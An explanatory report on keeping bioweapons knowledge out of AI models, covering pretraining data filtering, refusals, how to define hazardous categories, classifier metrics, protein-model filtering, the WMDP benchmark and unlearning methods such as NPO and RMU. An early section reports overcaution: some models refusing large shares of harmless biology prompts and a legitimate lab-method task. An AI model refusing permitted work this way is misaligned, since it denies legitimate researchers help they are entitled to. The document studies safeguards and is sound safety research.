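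Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced groups suggests that experts do gain significantly from AI. They may gain a great deal from a model's general ability, which category removal is supposed to preserve. Removal is therefore mainly a safeguard against novices, and it may do little to reduce the danger that the CB-2 threshold covers.

A classifier cannot reliably tell what a scientist intends, so Anthropic instead concluded from the cases that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users whose identity and institution it can check. Removing training data cannot distinguish between people either, unless the developer maintains a separate version of the model for vetted users.

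### The cost to legitimate researchers

Strict refusals also deny information to legitimate researchers, which is the usual objection to removing dual-use knowledge. In BioTIER's first results, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. Their refusals clustered on topics close to the hazardous ones, which BioTIER deliberately includes to test where a model starts refusing. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was refusing nearly two-thirds of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

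Strict refusals can send honest scientists to the models with the fewest safeguards. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) illustrates this problem, though with only one question and one grader. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research a method of preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models completed the task. Quick, a molecular biologist, gave the best open-weight report 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

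The effect of refusals on harmless prompts varies a good deal with how a developer sets them up. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter about hazardous prompts, its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, a newer model, refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Poor refusals are therefore a reason to improve refusals as well as to remove data. Refusals are also visible, so a scientist who gets one knows to look elsewhere or ask for access. A model that lacks the knowledge may instead give a confident wrong answer.

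Marshall and colleagues recommend both removal and refusal. They divide hazardous prompts into a narrow group about catastrophic topics and a wider group about dual-use research. They would remove text on the catastrophic topics from pretraining data and also have models refuse prompts about them. Verified scientists would keep access to the dual-use material, and everyone would have access to the rest of biology. This approach hinders science little, but it assumes that removing a narrow slice of text makes a model less dangerous.

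### A dispute about filtering

An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards has explained publicly why the company decided that filtering training data was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. The employee acknowledged that filtering is unusually attractive, because jailbreaks and stolen parameters wouldn't matter much if a model knew little about the subject. But when Anthropic filtered out only text directly related to such weapons, the effect on its models' abilities was relatively small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but probably by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to science, and the employee was not sure that the reduction in risk would be worth it.

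The employee also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried to account for this when filtering but still did not get enough assurance. It preferred classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. The employee limited this conclusion to chemistry and biology, and said filtering might suit subjects with few beneficial uses.

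A researcher who had helped train filtered models with about 7 billion parameters replied that outsiders could not assess this account without more detail. The researcher asked how much knowledge of related subjects Anthropic's filtered models had lost compared with an unfiltered one, and whether the company had used a simple word list or several stages of screening. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the damage in the researcher's own experiments. The remaining questions were whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

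The researcher agreed that crude filtering would be imprecise, but pointed out that better filtering had made small models score close to chance on WMDP with no notable loss on general biology questions. The researcher added that the dangerous knowledge might benefit only a few scientists, while the risk came from the general public. In that case, most people could use a model without it and registered biologists could use one with it. The researcher thought open-weight models still needed such measures, whatever the right answer for closed models, because users can easily remove safety training from open-weight models.

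Others in the discussion took the point about tools further, arguing that even after perfect filtering, a model might find the missing facts with a search engine or work them out. The developer would then have to train the model not to do this, or monitor it, and if either measure worked, filtering would be unnecessary. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry's safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives a related warning that AI agents may weaken safeguards on specialised biological software that depend on restricted access or withheld data.

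The argument about tools is sound only if monitoring almost never fails. If monitoring is imperfect, filtering still helps, because the model has to search for what it doesn't know, and each search is another chance to detect misuse. Nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer. The two main sides were also discussing different products, and filtering could be worthwhile for one and not the other. Anthropic's employee was defending a choice about large closed models and gave no figures, while the researcher's figures came from small models built to test safeguards for open release.

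### What developers disclose

OpenAI has made the clearest public statement by a large developer. In its model card for the open-weight gpt-oss models, the company wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its closed model GPT-4o (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). The sentence shows that OpenAI has filtered both an open and a closed model, but not what counted as hazardous, how much text the filters removed, or how much less the models knew afterward. The BioTIER score for gpt-oss-120B does not settle the last question, because the model's answers to the prompts it did not refuse may have been right or wrong.

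Academic researchers disclose more. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, report that their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. Stella Biderman, who worked on that project and heads the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She said they have the resources for such experiments but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and concerns about copyright.

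More recent system cards are not necessarily more specific. In the training data section of its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions a data processing pipeline that reduces personal information, but not the removal of hazardous biology. The company may have filtered such text without mentioning it there. A statement that a developer filtered "harmful" data can also be misleading, since the word often refers to offensive language. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, looked for harm reduction with search terms such as "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype", so it covers a different problem from dangerous knowledge.

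### Official rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions data filtering. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". Under Measure 5.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares with companies' own frameworks, signatories promise safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle".

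The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the Code's examples of such mitigations, which include filtering and cleaning training data, changing a model's behaviour and giving users access in stages. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists filtering, alongside refusal training and continuous monitoring. Neither list includes unlearning. Industry guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) names both filtering and unlearning, but calls their effectiveness an active area of research. BCLP describes the EU's examples as measures that "may be appropriate", so a company can sign the Code and rely on refusals and monitoring instead.

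## Where does a dangerous category begin and end?

A developer who wants to filter or unlearn text about biological weapons first has to decide which text that is. Some of it is easy to identify. Bogen and colleagues accept that a small part of the training data may be harmful in itself, or so open to misuse that a developer can reasonably leave it out. Most of the relevant text is harder to classify. A paper on a vaccine also describes the virus the vaccine protects against. Public health plans explain how an outbreak might spread through a city, histories of the Cold War describe government weapons programmes, and newspapers report on attacks and the trials that follow. All of this text relates to biological weapons, and almost all of it is useful to people who mean no harm.

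### Why the category has no natural edge

Dangerous categories are hard to define partly because subjects overlap. Bogen and colleagues note that supporters of unlearning often name a whole field, such as synthetic biology, as if a developer could simply target it, but they consider such topics too broad and vague to determine which training documents to remove.

Whether knowledge is dangerous also depends on who uses it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the example of detailed information about security flaws in software. The people who protect the software need this information, but an attacker could use the same document to break in, so labeling the document can't settle whether it is dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that unlearning removes a concept regardless of context. Refusal training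 at least lets a model respond to signs of a user's purpose, although users can fake those signs.

Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. If a developer classed all text about security flaws as dangerous and removed it, the model would be less useful to attackers but also worse at programming.

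Danger can also come from a combination of documents that are harmless separately, as in the school chemistry course. Barez and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a single fact, may have a fairly definite place in the training data. A capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, and nobody can trace it to particular documents. They therefore expect specific training examples to be the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally capabilities. Removing text is suited to eliminating specific examples, so it is a poor fit for preventing a capability.

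A precise definition would show an attacker what to look for, so it can itself be sensitive, like the precise collection of hazardous text that the unlearning method CUT was designed to avoid. Public tests have the same problem. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the developers of WMDP reviewed its questions and removed operationally sensitive information before releasing them. This made the test safe to publish, but it also means that WMDP measures knowledge near the dangerous material instead of knowledge of the material itself. If a developer keeps its definition secret, however, outsiders can't judge whether it drew the line in a sensible place.

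### Topic, hazard or capability

People who talk about removing "text on bioweapons" may mean text about that topic, text that would help someone do harm, or text that would give a model a dangerous ability. For chess, these three definitions would cover text about the game, text that would help someone cheat in a tournament, and text that would make a model trained on it play better. A biography of a chess champion is about chess but would hardly improve a model's play. A general textbook on searching through possible moves might improve it without mentioning chess.

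A definition by topic is the easiest to apply, because readers can usually agree on what a document is about. It also covers more harmless text than any other definition. The topic of biological weapons includes every history of the treaties that ban them, and the topic of virology includes most research on vaccines.

A hazard definition depends on what someone could do with the text. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help users get around unjust rules, classes knowledge as "independently dangerous" if someone could take it out of a helpful answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different situation. The history of a treaty would not meet this test. A category definition from the industry group MLCommons, which *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adapts, covers content that "promotes, supports, or provides guidance on" making, acquiring or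 using weapons of mass destruction. "Supports" could be read narrowly, or so broadly that it would include a good deal of ordinary science.

People can apply hazard definitions fairly consistently. When annotators working with Kale and Harris judged whether a concept had both good and harmful uses, their agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But the annotators could discard any example that remained unclear after discussion, whereas a filter has to keep or remove every document.

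A capability definition is based on what a model could do after learning from a text, rather than on the text itself. A past US executive order on AI, which Bogen and colleagues quote, addressed models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This wording describes the danger well but doesn't identify any documents that cause it.

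*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. It focuses on specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of prose. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Each higher level contains data from which a model could reasonably be expected to learn more worrying capabilities. Level 1 covers data that would teach a model only general patterns in the genomes and proteins of a large class of viruses, while level 4 covers data on changes that would make a virus more dangerous than its known forms. Researchers would need to meet stricter conditions to use data at the higher levels.

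Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme assumes that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its data, which they acknowledge may be wrong. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the scheme treats as especially important. If models can generalise well from limited kinds of data, the levels will need revision. The researchers describe their examples as preliminary and want scientists and policymakers to turn them into objective rules. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing it quickly would then do so much good, so the same data could move in or out of the category as outbreaks start and end.

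Of the three, a capability definition comes closest to the purpose of a safeguard, but it is very hard to apply to individual documents, because measuring what one document contributes would require training one model with it and another without it. Developers therefore usually sort documents by topic or hazard and then test the finished model's capabilities. If the test shows little change, they may have missed documents that fit their definition, or the definition may have left out text that contributes to the capability.

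### How developers draw the line

The simplest way to identify documents in a category is to search for keywords. A computer can search billions of documents with little computation, and anyone with access to the keyword list can see why a document was removed. But a list for chess that included "bishop" and "mate" would miss some game records and catch church news and wildlife documentaries. Measuring keyword density helps with passing mentions, but a vaccine paper may repeat the name of a virus as often as a dangerous document would.

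A language model can instead read each document and compare it with written rules, which some developers call a constitution. Rules can describe exceptions that a word list can't. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose rules for each harmful category also name related legitimate subjects. For chemical weapons, these include discussion of treaties, laboratory safety, decontamination, historical analysis and chemistry teaching that gives no operational detail. The developers trained the classifier on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, many of them paired with a harmful counterpart. They reasoned that an ordinary harmless prompt, such as a request for a recipe, would teach the classifier nothing about where the boundary lies.

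According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, whether text on the same subject is safe or unsafe depends on its intent, its specificity and how operational it is. Specificity and operational detail are properties of a document, so a filter for training data can use them too. Intent is less useful to such a filter because, while the wording of a request may reveal the user's purpose, a training document reveals at most its author's. A scientist may have written the document to help hospitals, but the people who later question the model may have other purposes.

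Developers can also label many examples as inside or outside the category and train a classifier on them. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, and a small one can process a huge collection with a reasonable amount of computing. It also learns any mistakes in the labels. Developers can combine tools, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they followed a keyword search with a classifier, or label smaller units of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) marks single tokens instead of whole documents, and warns that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

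The remaining option is to use official taxonomies, such as biologists' catalogues of known organisms and governments' lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. These are very useful when each item in the training data has a recorded identity, as a protein sequence in a scientific database does. A web page has no such record, so someone still has to decide which pages are about the listed organisms and which of those are dangerous.

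Developers usually have to revise the first boundary they draw. Barez and colleagues expect them to redefine what they want to unlearn several times as they discover new ways a harmful capability can appear. Classifiers on deployed models also need correction. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports that its system switched users to a weaker model over biology questions about 85% less often in tests after an update. Some of the earlier switches had affected people who wanted to interpret laboratory results or understand their symptoms. A filter for pretraining data would be harder to correct.

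### How to measure a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 about chess. A classifier flags 120 documents as chess, and 90 of them are. The other 30 are false positives, flagged documents that fall outside the category. The 10 chess documents it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong in the category, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the category that the classifier found, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

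A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall and terrible precision. Researchers often combine the two in a single number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Flagging all 10,000 documents would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

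F1 also depends on how common the category is in the test. The chess classifier wrongly flags 30 of the 9,900 other documents, or about 0.3%. In a test with 100 chess documents and only 100 others, it would make fewer than one such mistake on average, and its F1 would rise to about 0.95. In a collection with 10 chess documents among 10,000, it would find nine of them but still flag about 30 others, and its F1 would fall to about 0.37. The classifier is equally accurate on each kind of document in all three cases. Text about weapons makes up a tiny share of the internet, so a high F1 on a balanced test does not guarantee that most of what a filter removes from real training data will be harmful.

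Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a document counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more of the category but also removes more harmless text. F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, but a developer may consider it worse to leave dangerous text in the training data than to lose harmless text, or the reverse.

Recall can also overstate how much knowledge a filter removes, because it measures the share of targeted documents caught. If 50 documents state the same fact, a filter with a recall of 0.90 will miss about five, and the model may learn the fact from those. Missing five documents matters less if each contains only a fragment of the information.

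### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that compared several of these tools and then tested them on real training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove harmful information about CBRN weapons. They tried six ways of recognising it:

| Method | How it judges a document | What runs it |
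|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Compares the document with written rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Prompted classifier, second version | Does the same with rules about a different aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
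| FastText | Weighs words and pairs of words, using labelled examples | A very cheap word-based program |
| Named-entity match | Measures how densely names from a prepared list occur | A simple text search |

To compare them, Chen and colleagues needed documents they already knew to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated some. For harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For harmful ones, they gave questions from WMDP to a "helpful-only" version of Sonnet, which does not refuse dangerous requests. They left the named-entity match out of this comparison because it was designed to catch only some kinds of harm.

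The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining collection would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier for the full scan. They also tried letting the list of names flag documents in parallel with it and, separately, combining it with the prompted Sonnet classifier in a two-step filter.

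The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. The filtered model's lower scores could therefore not come from training on fewer documents. The researchers used WMDP questions to measure harmful knowledge, and tests of general academic knowledge, mathematics, code and prose to measure abilities the filter should not have affected. They paid particular attention to the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, which are closest to the removed material.

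Adding the classifier with the highest F1 made the filter worse. With the two-step filter, the model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. The list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. Chen and colleagues therefore used the small classifier alone.

They suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to capture in a short set of instructions, whereas a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that the instructions leave out. Sonnet may also have had an unfair advantage in the original comparison, because it was judging text that Sonnet had written. The slight rise could be chance. Still, the prompted classifier ranked first on the synthetic test, and that ranking did not predict which filter would work,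 so its score of 0.96 was poor evidence of how well it would filter real web documents.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but not its recall, because the samples didn't include the harmful documents that the filter missed.

At the threshold that they selected, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 percentage points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. Guessing alone scores 25% on WMDP, and Chen and colleagues counted only the part of the score above that:

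$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about a third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Correcting for guessing is reasonable, since no filter could be expected to push the score much below 25%. But a reader who sees only "33%" might imagine a much larger change than the actual drop of 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, those scores correspond to knowing about 12% and 8% of the answers. Neither model knew much of the tested material, so the experiment offers little guidance on how far the same filter would reduce the knowledge of a far more capable model.

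The model lost little harmless knowledge, and at the chosen threshold its scores did not drop significantly on any test of that knowledge. When the filter was too aggressive, it mainly reduced scores in chemistry and biology, where one would expect false positives. Mathematics scores varied across thresholds without a clear pattern. Chen and colleagues chose the filter and threshold after seeing how the models performed, which tends to make the final result look better than it should. Testing the chosen setting on new questions would have been fairer.

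The evidence from Chen and colleagues supports the claim that their filter removed some harmful knowledge with little measurable downside. This is more limited than their conclusion that they could separate harmful from harmless data effectively. They also say that how precisely anyone can target harmful information is an open question, since general scientific knowledge helps both malicious and legitimate users.

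### When the category has an official list

Some models learn from data that is much easier to sort than prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting letters hidden during training. Scientific databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can look up all the viral proteins and remove them.

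Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere used this to study filtering under unusually clean conditions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, following the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Their full collection contained about 49.5 million protein sequences.

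They defined nested tiers, each containing everything in the narrower ones. The narrowest tier they removed from the training data covered families of viruses that infect humans. The next covered families that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The one after that covered all viruses, and the widest also included proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral proteins. They assigned proteins to tiers using an official catalogue of organisms and a database of viruses and their hosts.

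Even this required some judgement. Maiwald and colleagues relied on government lists of controlled pathogens for a still narrower tier, which they used only in testing. They added nine entries by hand because the software could not match them to the catalogue, and removed one false match. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host listed in the database. These corrections are small compared with deciding whether millions of web pages are dangerous.

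Proteins in different organisms often have similar sequences because they descend from a common ancestor, and viruses and their hosts have exchanged genes during evolution. A model that never saw a particular viral protein could therefore learn many of its patterns from a similar protein in a bacterium or an animal. To remove those patterns too, the researchers searched the whole collection for sequences that resembled the viral ones. Removing viral proteins alone took out 0.878% of the collection, and including their relatives raised this to 4.77%, so about four in five of the sequences in this widest tier were not viral. A language model can similarly learn removed content from other documents that paraphrase or imply it. But while a computer can measure the similarity of two protein sequences by a fixed rule, there is no equally simple rule for deciding whether two documents teach the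 same thing.

On average, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not noticeably worse at predicting others. For models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.006 at any model size, even though filtering had also removed many related non-viral proteins.

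The researchers also tested whether models could predict how mutations affect a protein. They compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in the largest models. The smallest models showed no statistically clear decline, apparently because even those trained on unfiltered data had not learned much about the task.

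The effect of filtering grew with model size. As unfiltered models increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral mutations improved by 0.196, but models trained without viral proteins gained only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, the two gained almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. A third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, showed a similar pattern. Filtering lowered the viral score by 1.58 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.80 at 3 billion, while the largest model's non-viral score rose slightly. Larger models can learn more from the viral data, so they lose more when it is missing. If the same holds for other kinds of model, experiments on small ones will underestimate how much filtering can remove from large ones.

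Widening the category had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. Narrow filters had little effect on viral families that they left in the data, so a narrow filter protects only against the families it removes. This finding also gives some support to the assumption behind the Biosecurity Data Levels, because the models did not readily learn one family's patterns from data about others.

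Further training restored the lost performance at modest cost.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, so differences between model sizes are less certain than they look. They think longer training would have increased the effects of filtering. They also stress that they measured ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. A precisely defined category can still match the danger poorly. "All viruses" includes many that threaten nobody, and The New York Times (2026) points out that doctors use viruses to carry genes into the cells of people with genetic disorders.

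Developers of biological models had already adopted this kind of filter. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion base pairs (the units of DNA) from organisms across all domains of life, but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then confirmed that the model was bad at predicting those genomes, and that its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. They deliberately excluded more than the viruses that threaten people. Brian Hie, one of the developers, told The New York Times that they "just wanted to be extra careful".

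*Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3, a later model in the same line as ESM-2, also removed viral sequences and officially listed agents from the training data for their open version. Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on tests about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so no one can tell from its poor scores how much of the weakness came from the filter. They therefore trained an unfiltered model of every size in their own study.

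Not every developer thinks such an exclusion is necessary. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model that was built to study viruses and would be useless without viral data. Its developers considered the risk to people low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

Official lists also have limits that matter more as models improve. The US government's list of controlled agents and toxins has only 63 entries, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS expects that screening synthetic DNA orders against such lists will miss future AI-designed sequences that match no known agent. A training-data filter that relies on a list has a similar weakness, since it can remove data about known threats but can't identify data that would help a model design a new one.

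## How is a category unlearned from a model that is already trained?

To unlearn a category, a developer needs text that represents it, a training objective that makes the model forget it, and a test of whether the unlearning worked. For hazardous knowledge, most researchers take the text and the test from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released WMDP along with RMU, an unlearning method that newer papers still use for comparison.

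### What WMDP contains

WMDP has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark*, so counts in other papers can differ. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions the attacker might ask. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

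To keep the public test safe, the experts asked about topics related to the dangerous knowledge, which can indicate whether a model has that knowledge. Some questions cover a precursor, which someone would have to learn first. Others cover a less sensitive related topic, or one component of something that needs several. The questions mostly concern attack rather than defence, because a model that forgot laboratory safety rules would be less useful to honest people.

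In biology and chemistry, two more specialists checked each question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This result supports using the public questions as a proxy, but it covers only one model and one unlearning method. Li and colleagues also warn that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

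For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that a language model had screened for relevance. Li and colleagues wanted methods that could remove a whole subject after seeing only samples of it, so they never used the questions for unlearning. The biology test was easier than this suggests, because the forget set included the papers from which the experts had written the questions.

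Li and colleagues also collected harmless text about biology and computing for the retain set, but used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar text could teach the model some of what it was supposed to forget. As a result, the training did little to protect the model's knowledge of harmless biology in particular, and the model got worse at related subjects such as introductory virology.

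Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring what a model knew, but were less sure that removing the knowledge would reduce the danger enough to justify the damage to general abilities. They also released tests for unlearning economics, law or physics, with textbooks as the forget set, for researchers who prefer a harmless category.

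### Raising the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $y$ is a piece of text from the forget set, $x$ is the text before it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$.

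This quantity has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 100% to 1% reduces the quantity by about 4.6, and cutting the probability again from 1% to 0.01% reduces it by another 4.6. The algorithm therefore keeps changing the model long after the model has forgotten the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". When they used gradient ascent to remove invented authors from a model in the TOFU test, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. It briefly came closer to the reference model, then moved away again.

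The usual remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the retain set, a method called gradient difference. But this still does not limit how much training on the forget set can change the model. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), gradient difference lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 63.6% to 24.0%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 57.7% to 26.9%. Both final scores are about what guessing would give.

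Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss that eases off by itself. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model before unlearning, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as a text becomes less likely. The loss can't go below zero, so once a text is much less likely than it was under the original model, lowering its probability further barely reduces the loss. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient for a text at a tenth of its original probability is only about 18% as large as it would be under gradient ascent. The name comes from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, whereas NPO uses only the worse ones. On TOFU,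 NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors, while older methods already struggled with a tenth.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that comparing each text's probability with its probability under the original model misdirects the unlearning. If the original model already gave a passage a low probability, there is little to unlearn, but NPO still trains the model to push that probability much lower. It gives too little weight to passages the model had memorised well. Their version, SimNPO, leaves out $\pi_0$ and adjusts for text length.

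### Redirecting the model's activations

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works inside the model instead of on its predictions. A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU pushes the activations for the forget set towards a meaningless point, using the loss

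$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c \cdot \mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2\right]$$

In this formula, $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ ranges over those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being changed. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between the activations and the target.

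A similar loss protects the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is what the same layer produces in an unmodified copy of the original model, so this loss grows as the activations on ordinary text move away from the original ones. RMU minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. To save memory, RMU changes parameters only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

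If the training succeeds, every token in a hazardous text produces nearly the same large activations. The later layers can barely distinguish the tokens, and they cannot process activations of that size properly. RMU grew out of CUT, an earlier method that steered a model towards behaving like a novice. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that steering in a random direction worked just as well as steering towards the novice. The comparison with a novice was therefore misleading, because the method disrupts the model's processing of the subject rather than returning the model to its state before it learned the subject.

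Li and colleagues reported these results in 2024, as percentages of correct answers before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

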